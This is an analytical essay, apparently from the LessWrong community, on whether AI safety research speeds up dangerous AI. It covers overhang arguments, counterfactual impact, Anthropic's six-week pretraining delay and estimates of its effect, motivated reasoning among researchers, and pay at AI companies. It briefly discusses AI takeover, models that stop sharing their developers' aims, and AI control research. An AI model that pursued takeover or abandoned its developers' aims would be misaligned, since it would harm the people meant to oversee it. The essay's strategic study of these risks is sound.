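An overhang is unused potential that could make later progress sudden. If chips become cheaper and more plentiful while nobody trains large models, the first developer to start can make a large leap in capabilities. Christiano used this idea to argue that RLHF and early investment in language models had brought powerful AI forward by less than it seemed. Avoiding RLHF, he wrote, meant "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later", because people would go on underestimating AI and then discover their mistake. He also thought it much better for the first transformative AI systems to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company can suddenly spend ten times as much only if it has been spending little.

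Ngo attacked the argument in *What just happened?*, and in August 2026 a commenter there defended it in what is probably its strongest form. The commenter wrote that everyone agrees speeding up AI now makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, but that progress will then be slower at each level of capability because the world will have fewer chips when it gets there. On this view, the months that matter most are those just before AI becomes able to take over, when researchers can study nearly dangerous models and governments have something concrete to react to, so it may be worth giving up some earlier months to get more of them.

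As a hypothetical example, suppose that work done today brings the dangerous stage forward by 12 months, and that the stage lasts 16 months instead of 12 because fewer chips are available. Safety researchers lose 12 ordinary months and gain 4 dangerous ones, so they benefit overall only if a month at the dangerous stage is worth more than three ordinary months. In general, if the longer dangerous stage restores a fraction *f* of the lost time, a month in that stage has to be worth more than 1/*f* ordinary months.

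For parallel work that could easily be true, because there will be more researchers near the end, with more money, real failures to examine and AI systems to help them. For the serial work in Soares's model, a month is worth the same whenever it comes, so the trade is a net loss whenever *f* is less than one. Much of the disagreement over overhangs is therefore the same disagreement over serial work, though people seldom argue it in those terms.

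It also matters how long the dangerous stage would have lasted anyway. Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that differing views on this account for much of the remaining disagreement. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Someone who expects that already has plenty of late months and shouldn't give up much to get four more.

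Ngo had several objections. In the most basic model of progress, things take time, so doing them earlier lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually contribute more to its own improvement, which suggests that an early push compounds. A local bottleneck could in principle override this. But people had used the overhang argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment, public awareness and work on getting more out of existing models. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to slow progress later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers haven't yet found a reason to work on.

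Chips were the best remaining candidate, since factories take years to build. Ngo thinks this candidate looks weak too, because investment has been enormous. AI investment made up 39% of the growth in US output in the first nine months of 2025.

Ngo's last objection concerns a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it, and progress becomes very fast without any new chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take it seriously. Ngo thinks they can't consistently do so while excusing earlier acceleration by arguing that a shortage of chips would slow progress later.

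The defender has a good but limited answer to this. A software-driven takeoff still depends on chips, and AIs doing research with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of themselves. An earlier takeoff would have fewer chips, so it would be slower. This also answers the objection about compounding. An early push can make AI more capable at every future date and still slow progress at each level of capability, because AI will reach each level when there are fewer chips. The defender conceded that impressive demonstrations attract investment in chips, which works against the argument, and hadn't worked out the details.

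ChatGPT was such a demonstration. Another commenter argued that a software-driven takeoff in the next few years would probably coincide with the fastest growth in chip investment. There would be fewer chips than a decade later, but their number would be rising fast during the takeoff. The commenter concluded that attempts to use up the overhang had been "approximately pessimally timed", but allowed that the matter isn't settled.

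Several people who were not inclined to agree with Ngo conceded part of his argument here. Marks, who thinks most of Christiano's case for RLHF has held up well, wrote that the arguments about overhang seem bad or half-baked in retrospect, and credited Ngo's point about software. A commenter who defended working at AI companies had once found the argument about chips extremely convincing, but now doubted that the effect was large. This commenter thought that if the boom in language models had come four years later, the better chips available by then wouldn't have made it go much faster.

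A different version of the argument held up better: companies would have rushed to buy chips whenever the race began, and a later race would have been steeper. During the extra early years, only MIRI and a handful of others would have been thinking about alignment. The commenter who proposed this version said that somebody should work it out with numbers, and that some numbers would reverse the conclusion. Nobody in the thread estimated *f*. The defender of the strong form couldn't point to any thorough written case for it beyond Christiano's posts and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. So the argument gives a reason to expect some of the lost time to come back, but no good reason to think enough of it does.

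The same test applies to plans for slowing AI down. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could leap ahead if the limit ended. They still support the proposal, arguing that such an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the serial time gained first, and that a limit that lasts or is lifted gradually might never release the overhang.

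*Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because if the late months are the valuable ones, they are also the time to pause. But it shows how much the case for hurrying early depended on people being willing to slow down later. If they aren't, the early months are lost, and the only compensation is whatever benefit comes from having a smaller stock of chips.

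### Someone else will do it

A project does not make powerful AI arrive sooner if somebody else would have made the same advance on the same day. People usually make this argument about one researcher at a time, and it can be true of each researcher even when their combined work speeds up AI a lot.

Suppose ten researchers could each build a certain product, which would bring dangerous AI a year closer. Each reasons that if they refuse, one of the others will build it a day later, so their own contribution is one day. These contributions add up to only ten days, which leaves 355 days of the speedup attributed to nobody. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, would assign each researcher an equal share of 36.5 days.

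An equal share divides the blame, but it doesn't predict what happens if one person leaves. If the other nine will go ahead regardless, one day is the right prediction. That prediction is wrong when their decisions are connected, as they often are among people who find the same arguments convincing. One person's public refusal may also make it easier for others to refuse. For reasons like these, Ngo advises people to assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves. He compares the alternative to investing in a bubble and planning to sell just before it bursts, when everyone else has the same plan.

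The commenter who had changed their mind about chips imagined the whole group choosing together and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that if everyone worried about AI had quit capabilities work 15 years ago, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly. No company leaders would now be on record about the danger, and anyone warning a senator would look like a complete outsider. Ngo's advice is about how many decisions to count at once. To work out their total effect, people still have to add up the benefits of the group's choice as well as its harms.

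There are few cases in which people held something back and could see what followed. One is chain-of-thought prompting. Ngo reports that an independent researcher known as Janus knew of it more than a year before it became mainstream and didn't publicise it widely because of concern about capabilities. Another person, who had pressed the open research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about it, commented that it was unclear in retrospect whether this had made any difference, and wasn't sure about doing the same again. Chain of thought is a simple idea that anyone experimenting with a language model might discover, so this is about the most favourable case possible for the argument that someone else will do it.

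Soares distinguished mainstream projects from unusual ones. If a mainstream project speeds up AI, somebody else was probably a few months behind. An unusual project is less likely to speed up AI, but if it does, the effect may be large because nobody else was about to do the same work. RLHF was unusual in 2017 and mainstream by the time companies were selling chatbots, so the excuse that someone else would soon have done the work was much weaker for the people who began it than for those who joined later.

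Companies and countries use the argument as well. American developers often say that if they slow down, China will get there first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they learn from the outputs of American models, published techniques and methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held new models back from release for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Limiting the computing power that American companies may use would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

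### Problems that companies will solve anyway

The question of replacement also applies to the benefits of safety work. Raemon, a LessWrong user, raised it with Marks in the replies to *What just happened?*, building on Wei Dai's distinction between legible safety problems, which companies and governments can easily recognise, and illegible ones. A chatbot that insults customers is a legible problem, but it is much harder to see whether a model will keep sharing its developers' aims when it no longer needs those developers, and harder to explain that problem to a chief executive.

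Companies will work on the legible problems sooner or later because they have to. If safety researchers help them do it sooner, AI advances faster and something goes visibly wrong sooner, but people then have about as much time to respond as they would have had otherwise. The time lost is in the years before that, when a few people could have been working on obscure problems that nobody was funding. Raemon granted that much of that work would lead nowhere, but thought that even knowing which approaches were dead ends would be useful when the crisis came. Without a specific argument to the contrary, such as one about overhangs or company culture, Raemon expected commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless".

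One person replied that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to want to fix it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop until it is fixed. If the world doesn't stop, there is no guarantee of having the same amount of time afterwards, and already having a solution could make a real difference. They did accept a weaker version of the argument, in which companies and governments respond to legible problems like a thermostat, so extra work on those problems matters less than it appears to. That makes it especially valuable to turn obscure problems into legible ones. They also thought most technical staff at Anthropic would do a lot more good at an outside organisation or a government body that tests AI systems.

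Another commenter thought Raemon was describing an impossible world, in which companies release models at the same rate without aligning them. The commenter argued that a company can't sell a model it can't align, and without sales it struggles to pay for the next one. This is a fair point about Raemon's timetable, but it makes the harm from acceleration larger. If alignment is one of the main things holding up each new model, solving the part needed to sell models makes the next one come sooner.

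A commercially useful project therefore tends to have a small U, because its understanding would have arrived anyway, and a large d, because companies will use the result quickly. An obscure project tends to have a larger U and a smaller d, but it is much more likely to produce nothing. Raemon's rule works best for people who have a promising obscure problem to turn to. Telling everyone else to leave legible problems alone gains some time before powerful AI arrives, but this only helps if somebody uses that time.

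### How much a six-week delay buys

Besides the value of a lost day, the other unknown is how many days are lost to a given action. An explicit model now provides some estimates, although they concern slowing down. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

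Lifland reported the next day that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since six weeks may well lose Anthropic its place in the race and still barely change when somebody builds dangerous AI.

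Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their figures aren't an independent check on Lifland's.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
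| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
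| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The figure for pretraining is small mainly because it assumes that research continues. Anthropic's staff and existing models keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and can use what they find when the run starts. Companies can also improve a model a great deal after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that matches or beats the best human AI researchers. If they are wrong, and each further step needs a better pretrained model, a delay to pretraining would slow progress more than estimated.

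The estimates also depend on how the group's forecasting model estimates when AI will automate programming. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model needs a figure for how much "effective compute" an automated programmer requires. They originally based that figure on the length of programming task that AI systems can complete, but people disagreed strongly about how to extend the trend. By August 2026 they preferred to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, which means engineers work three times as fast. A small change in the doubling time changes the forecast considerably, and Lifland describes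 the results for waiting periods as medians of wide distributions.

The estimates cover only dates and leave out what Anthropic's researchers learn in the six weeks, which was the purpose of the delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong announcement, also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the change in the date.

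With those cautions, the figure gives a rough scale for d. If the effect is proportional, a safety project that let one leading company start a pretraining run a week earlier would bring dangerous AI 8 to 12 hours closer. The imaginary field of 1,000 researchers would then lose about 0.9 to 1.4 person-years of understanding, which a good project can make up for but a mediocre one may not. Most safety papers change any company's schedule by far less than a week.

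A waiting period applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next, so 14 days of waiting grows into a delay of more than a month by the time of superintelligence. Anything that shortens the same loop should compound in the same way. If companies turned automated researchers like those Chen and colleagues built to fix alignment faults to capabilities work, they could shorten the loop for every later model. That would bring superintelligence forward by much more than a week's head start on one training run would.

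The figure is also a poor guide to RLHF because it describes one company changing its schedule while everyone else's plans stay roughly the same. ChatGPT changed everyone else's plans, and scaling up a model of one company's delay can't account for that.

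## How motivated reasoning distorts the estimate

Every figure in the estimate is a guess, usually made by someone who wants to continue their project. The commenter in the d0themath thread warned that motivated reasoning "will whisper" the flattering answer. Psychologists have studied for decades how wishes can bias even careful people. Their work helps identify which parts of the estimate are easiest to bias and how someone might tell a biased estimate from an honest mistake.

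### From a wish to a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on how wishes affect judgement and argued that people who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough, but the wish affects which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind while they build it.

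In one experiment, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded some people that introverts do better academically and others that extraverts do, then asked everyone to recall their own past behaviour. Those persuaded that introverts do better tended to recall introverted episodes first, and recalled more of them. They could do this without inventing anything, because most people have been shy on some occasions and outgoing on others.

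What people want can also affect which rules they use to reason. Ginossar and Trope used a puzzle in which a witness to a hit-and-run accident says that the car was a green cab. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time and only 15% of the city's cabs are green. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 green cabs and mistake 17 others for green, so a cab reported as green is green in 12 cases out of 29, or 41%. Most people ignore how rare green cabs are. But people asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer took it into account, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. They apparently found this better rule because it helped their client, though Kunda noted that they may simply have thought harder.

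People check other people's evidence more strictly when they dislike its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited supporters and opponents of capital punishment and gave each person two studies with different methods, one finding that the penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. People criticised the methods of whichever study went against them, citing small samples or missing controls, and the two groups finished further apart than they had started. But the experimenters had given them a list of criticisms to draw on, and before anyone saw that list, reading a single study moved both groups towards its conclusion. People apparently reject unwelcome evidence only when they have a respectable reason to, and on a forum like LessWrong, someone has usually posted such reasons for both sides.

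The need for a plausible case also limits how far wishes can shift people's beliefs. Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as enjoyable and exciting. On a scale from −5 to 5, the task had started at about −0.45, and people who had praised it later rated it 1.35, well short of the enthusiasm they had expressed. In a similar experiment, people who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it.

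Later research found that attitudes shift in this way when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, apparently because they don't want to think of themselves as bad or foolish. A safety researcher who takes a job that may speed up dangerous AI fits this description closely. If the experiments are a guide, the shift will be small, but it may move the researcher from thinking the job does slightly more harm than good to thinking the reverse, which is enough to keep them in it.

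Someone who has built a case from true premises and accepted rules feels objective, but doesn't see the case they would have built if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge scientific evidence, wrote in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this too.

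Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, made a similar point about AI safety in the comments on *What just happened?*. Kulveit thinks people's beliefs shift until the attractive option looks harmless or even helpful, and that people seldom knowingly decide to endanger everyone for money. Kulveit doesn't think intelligence helps, because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

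### Could prior beliefs explain the experiments?

In the 1970s, psychologists objected that every experiment of this kind could be explained without motivated reasoning. People might reject a result because it looked unlikely given what they already believed. Supporters of capital punishment, for instance, may have had reasons to expect that it works, and it is sensible to examine a surprising result more closely.

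Kunda tried to rule this out with an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced by the article than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot and men who consumed little showed no such difference, although men presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine as women. Even the women differed only when the article described the risk as serious, so doubt depended on what the reader stood to lose.

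Sherman and Kunda then gave people a detailed account of a study. In one version caffeine sped up a serious disease, which was bad news for heavy consumers, and in the other it slowed the disease, which was bad news for light consumers. In both versions, people who got bad news listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated its parts as less sound. But they still rated the strong parts above the weak ones, so they had read the study carefully despite their bias.

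Kunda conceded that, as a group, the experiments on how people judge research could be explained by prior beliefs rather than motivation, because people with different stakes usually have different beliefs too. The few experimenters who tried to rule out prior beliefs got similar results. These experiments are more than 35 years old, and nobody in them was judging their own life's work. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three questions that remain open in the field. The experiments are good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but we can't use them to work out how much it affects a researcher's estimates of U and d.

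### Where the calculation leaves room

The three guesses that make up U, the understanding a project yields, are all vague. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, because they can define the trait by qualities they have. The tendency weakened when the experimenters asked people to use specific definitions.

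"Relevant understanding" is at least as open to interpretation as sensitivity. A researcher who has found an interesting structure inside a model can call the finding relevant by imagining a version of the alignment problem where it would matter. Ngo similarly argues in *What just happened?* that because the future could go in many ways, people who want to have an impact, or whose employers reward a certain kind of work, can easily dwell on the possibilities that suit them.

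They can also use general facts selectively, as the green cab company's lawyers did. Most research papers change very little. A researcher who remembers this while estimating d, the acceleration, will conclude that the project can hardly speed anything up, and will usually be right. The same fact implies that the project will probably teach the field very little, but the researcher may not think of it when estimating U.

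Checking bad news more strictly than good news can distort the result even if each estimate is honest. In the earlier example, the field loses about 2.7 units of understanding for each lost day, and project B yields 3 units without losing any days. Suppose a careful estimate of project A's yield is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 units, and a careful estimate of its acceleration is equally likely to be half a day, one day or two days. One researcher keeps the first estimates, while another redoes an estimate once if it is the worst of the three possible values and keeps the new one.

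| | Keeps first estimates | Redoes the worst ones once |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of U | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Average estimate of d, in days | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Average net understanding | +3.8 | +5.9 |
| How often A looks better than B | 56% | 84% |

Both researchers use the same methods, and neither writes down an implausible figure. Someone who kept redoing the worst estimates until they went away would always choose A. The limit Kunda described gives little protection here, because it rules out only conclusions that look unreasonable, and everything in this range looks reasonable. Checking a surprising number is good practice, but the bias comes from failing to check the pleasant ones as well.

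Motivated reasoning can distort the counterfactual even more easily, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Suppose a result would bring dangerous AI ten days closer if nobody else were going to find it. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that others would have found it at the same time should count five days. One who is 90% sure should count one day, and one who is 95% sure should count half a day. Few people can tell whether they are 90% or 95% sure of this, but the higher figure halves the estimated harm.

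Researchers also have to decide who counts as "others". A commenter on *What just happened?* compared working on AI to make it safer with throwing things on a bonfire to slow it down, which could work with ice but usually makes the fire bigger. Ngo replied that it depends on what people count as the fire. Ngo thinks most AI safety people mean anyone who works on capabilities, while safety staff at Anthropic mean anyone who works on capabilities somewhere else. This is a critic's description of Anthropic, and Marks, who works there, says that advancing Anthropic ahead of its rivals is not the main reason for his work. But anyone who doesn't count their own employer will underestimate d.

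In most fields, failure eventually corrects this kind of error, but Ngo doubts it will in this one. Marks's plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next can work only if no generation takes over. Ngo answered that companies have no solid signal of how close they are to a takeover, so they can keep believing the plan is working until it fails.

Even a fair search through the evidence would favour going ahead because, as Marks pointed out, the effects of doing something are easier to observe than the effects of not doing it. People who look back on their strategies therefore overrate action, especially action that gains them the power to do more. Kulveit gave the example of a retreat in early 2023, where the Prague group discussed how language models were held back by having nowhere to write out their thoughts, and how software built around them could help them act as agents. The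 group thought these ideas offered easy ways to make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Nobody can identify any delay in AI capabilities that resulted from this decision, whereas published papers would have been easy to point to.

### Chains of justification

A researcher can also defend a project by pointing to its effect on other projects. Ngo suggested sorting work by its distance from the problem. Type 1 work is meant to address the hard parts of alignment directly. Type 2 work is meant to produce more type 1 work, type 3 to produce more type 2, and so on.

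Ngo used these types to give a simplified history of the field. MIRI's theory and Christiano's early theoretical proposals were type 1. Christiano's work on RLHF at OpenAI was type 2, because he hoped it would lead to better ways of supervising AI, and people began to treat it as typical alignment research. Amodei's work on larger language models was type 3, because stronger models would help projects like Christiano's. According to Ngo, Amodei's arguments were dodgy but nobody said so publicly, so people came to see him as a typical example of someone who cares about alignment, and this helped him build Anthropic.

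Indirect work can be valuable, as building better telescopes (type 2 work) was for astronomy. But small errors in estimating each step's chance of success multiply. Suppose type 3 work helps only if it leads to good type 2 work, which leads to good type 1 work, which solves part of the problem. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance. Someone slightly more hopeful, who gives each step 70%, would estimate 34% for the chain, nearly three times as high. The harm doesn't depend on these steps, because capabilities increase as soon as developers train a stronger model.

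A long chain can still be worthwhile if the work it leads to helps hundreds of researchers at once. This is the best argument for type 3 work, but it requires another estimate, of how many researchers would be helped, and the person making that estimate would like it to be large.

Ngo worries in particular about circular chains, which a term as vague as "alignment research" can hide. For example, a company might justify a stronger model by saying that its safety team needs one to study oversight, and justify the oversight research by saying that it will make the next stronger model safe to build. Both claims may be true without the company ever naming a problem that would be solved at the end. Ngo complains that the community can no longer tell such arguments from sound ones, but does not accuse any particular person of arguing in a circle.

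The whole field can make an error like this without any one person making it. One example is Ngo's "bottleneck of the gaps", in which everyone assumes that somebody else is working on the limiting input. Besides algorithms and investment, Ngo mentions safety advocates in Washington who have worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get US visas, and several people in AI governance who have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. If they all assume that their own input isn't the limiting one, some of them must be wrong, because something does limit progress.

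### Other explanations for the same choices

That pattern can arise without any motivated reasoning. People who sincerely believe that chips are the bottleneck will feel free to work on algorithms, and people who sincerely believe that algorithms are the bottleneck will feel free to work on chips. Together they speed up both, although each group has acted sensibly given its beliefs.

A reply in the d0themath thread described a similar selection effect in publishing. The people most willing to publish are those most able to convince themselves that their research is safe, in some cases because they don't know how to tell. Suppose five researchers have the same result, and publishing it would bring dangerous AI one day closer. If each one's honest estimate is equally likely to be half a day, one day or two days, there is an 87% chance that at least one will estimate half a day, and that person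 is the most likely to publish. The estimates behind published work will therefore tend to be too low even if nobody's wishes affected them.

Some people may not be making an estimate at all. Another commenter on *What just happened?* thought that the safety community lacks a leader, so people copy whatever its most respected members are doing without knowing why. The commenter's example was AI control. In the commenter's opinion, the researchers who made it prominent had reasons particular to them and to the circumstances, and many junior people who followed them more or less wasted their time.

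One reader largely agreed with Ngo that alignment researchers had sped AI up, but thought this was due more to deep disagreement than to motivated reasoning. Alignment is poorly understood, and people who start from different assumptions will rank the same projects differently. If AI systems will eventually do most of the alignment work, say 90% of it, then a project that advances capabilities more than alignment can still do good by making those systems better at that work. Some people, especially among effective altruists, also care more about how good the future will be if humanity survives than about raising the chance of survival, so by their standards acceleration does less harm. The reader still thought there was heavy motivated reasoning at Anthropic.

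Disagreement alone could certainly have effects this large. The safety researchers in the TASTE study had no stake in the proposals they ranked, yet they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Experts who differ that much about quality will choose very different projects even without motivated reasoning.

But disagreement and bias can also occur together. The belief that AI will do 90% of the alignment work is convenient for somebody whose job is making AI more capable. They might adopt it because they want it to be true and then reason from it without error, so a critic who checked only their logic would miss the bias.

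### Does a bad motive make a bad argument?

A commenter whom Ngo calls Lukas questioned how Ngo could know that people had been rationalising. Lukas thought Ngo could establish this by showing that the work's downsides outweighed its benefits on any clear-eyed assessment, which would require estimating the downsides. Alternatively, Ngo could show that the arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalisation explained them better than an honest attempt to weigh the positives. Lukas wasn't convinced that this was true of Christiano's defence of RLHF.

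Ngo admitted being unable to do the accounting because the arguments depend on counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate. Ngo pointed out that people often appeal to a counterfactual without specifying it, and that Christiano's post originally did not mention ChatGPT, an omission Ngo considered far below Christiano's usual standards. This is a fair criticism of the post but much weaker evidence about Christiano's motives, since he discussed ChatGPT in detail, with estimates, after Habryka raised it in the comments.

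Even if Ngo could prove that someone had a motive, their conclusion could still be true, but their endorsement would be less informative. Suppose that disinterested researchers approve of 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, while researchers with a stake approve of 95% of good projects and 80% of bad ones. If an outsider thinks a project has a 50% chance of being good, a disinterested researcher's approval should raise that to 80%, but approval from a researcher with a stake should raise it only to 54%. In the second case, the outsider has to examine the argument itself.

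Critics should apply the same discount to their own judgments. Kahan warns that seeing motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with you may itself be a symptom of it. One commenter told Ngo that contrarian posts had brought plenty of upvotes and respect, perhaps more than a job at OpenAI had.

### Telling bias from disagreement

Some of the evidence of bias in AI safety comes from people describing their own. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help use up an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Looking back, Ngo describes "flinching away" from the possibility of no longer taking Altman's claims at face value. While writing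 *What just happened?*, Ngo also found that he had once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi that touched on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

The downvote was recorded at the time, but the rest of Ngo's account relies on memory. In an experiment Kunda described, Ross, McFarland and Fletcher led people to believe that brushing their teeth was bad for them, and those people then remembered brushing less often than people who had been told the opposite. Someone who has turned against OpenAI may similarly remember having had more doubts, or worse motives, than they did. Ngo's confession is still stronger evidence than an accusation against someone else, because it reflects badly on him.

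People's later career choices are another kind of evidence. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that works on alignment theory, which is surprising if they mainly wanted to work on whatever felt important. Ngo replied that the main mechanism is instead that people join a prestigious, well-paid company and then tend to do what their colleagues approve of. On this account, they have less to gain by staying after a few years, so their leaving is only weak evidence against the theory. That may be true, but if the theory fits leaving nearly as well as staying, then staying is hardly evidence for it either.

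A more informative test is whether a conclusion changes when one of the reasons for it fails. Several people who had accepted the overhang argument said in 2026 that it now looked weak, which is evidence against the view that people in the field can't give up convenient arguments. But if someone had said that overhang made up a third of their case for working on RLHF, dropping the argument should make their opinion of that work noticeably less favourable. If their opinion stays the same and a new reason has replaced the old one, the conclusion probably came before the reasons. This test requires a record of how much weight the person gave each reason at the start, and few people have written one.

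Someone could also adapt Kunda's caffeine experiment by comparing researchers who have a stake in a project with others who share their beliefs about AI but, like the men in her experiment, have no stake. Colleagues in the same group who work on something else might do. Both groups would read the same evidence that the project speeds up AI and rate how convincing it was. If only beliefs affected the ratings, the two groups should give similar ones. If those with a stake were consistently harder to convince, and more so when the harm described was serious, that would be good evidence of bias. Because researchers know more about their own projects than their colleagues do, the evidence would have to be a complete study that both groups could judge equally well.

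Job changes are a natural version of this test. If people at AI companies think acceleration does little harm because companies attract people who already think so, their opinions should be about the same before and after they join. If taking the job changes their opinions, as the experiments on freely chosen behaviour would suggest, their estimates of d should fall after they accept it. New information at the company could also lower their estimates, so it would help to compare people who joined with people who turned down similar offers.

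As a rough test of whether he is doing research mainly to help Anthropic win, Marks asks how he would feel about other companies reading it. If he thinks it would be good for every AI developer to know about the work, that probably isn't his main motive. He acknowledges that he has published less recently and that this may be a bad sign. Some of his unpublished work is too routine to write up, some involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. He also says he could still be rationalising the value of his work in other ways.

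## Status, money and careers

Researchers usually want to continue a project for ordinary reasons. If their results make models more capable, they can expect better-paid jobs, more computing power for their next experiments and attention from industry leaders. They have little to gain from dropping the project for safety's sake, because they will have no paper for others to read or cite.

### What the work pays

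OpenAI does not publish its pay, but American companies that hire from abroad must report base salaries to the government. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* lists the figures from filings up to December 2025. It also cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that OpenAI's more than 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million each in stock. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's analysis, reports that OpenAI's 2025 pay was 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public, and about seven times what Google paid in 2003.

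Safety research can pay well too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes an opening at OpenAI to study the risks of AI systems that help improve themselves. METR, the non-profit that Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022, tests new models for dangerous abilities. It offers up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview with her.

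| Job | Yearly pay | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, OpenAI | $245,000–$685,000 | Base salary | Dagens |
| Research engineer, OpenAI | $210,000–$460,000 | Base salary | Dagens |
| Safety researcher, OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000 | Advertised pay | IBTimes UK |
| Best-paid opening at METR | $503,000 | Advertised pay | 金融界 |
| Average OpenAI employee | $1.5 million | Stock only | Dagens |

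METR can compete on salary, since its top figure is higher than anything in the range OpenAI advertised for the safety job. The gap in total pay comes from stock, which a non-profit can't offer. OpenAI's average stock award is about three times METR's highest salary, though awards probably vary greatly between employees, and METR is not a typical non-profit. Barnes says METR can raise the money it needs, but that its 35 staff are too few because researchers are scarce. A much lower-paid safety researcher, commenting in the thread on Ngo's post, thought a capabilities job would very likely pay ten times his current income.

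Safety researchers at an AI company presumably receive stock, as capabilities researchers do, and the stock gains value when the company's models sell. So money gives people a strong reason to work at an AI company and think well of it, but a much weaker reason to choose a capabilities project over a safety project once there.

Other rewards do depend on the project. A method that makes a model more capable produces a higher score that any reader can check. Alignment research seldom has such a score, and the experts in the TASTE study barely agreed on which proposals were better. A reputation in alignment therefore depends more on who vouches for the work, and it is easy to go by a well-known employer. Companies can also give their researchers early access to new models, which Nanda's team considered one reason for the success of Lindsey's group at Anthropic.

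People in the thread on *What just happened?* described career rewards beyond salary. Ngo wrote that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Another person, who cares a great deal about AI safety, had still needed a grant and an official title to do anything significant, and wanted a job that made sense to new acquaintances and to their mother. A third recalled that when Amodei took up machine learning, he stayed up late writing code and said he could be really good at it. The commenter found this motive easier to believe than arguments about overhangs.

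### Selection, socialisation and self-justification

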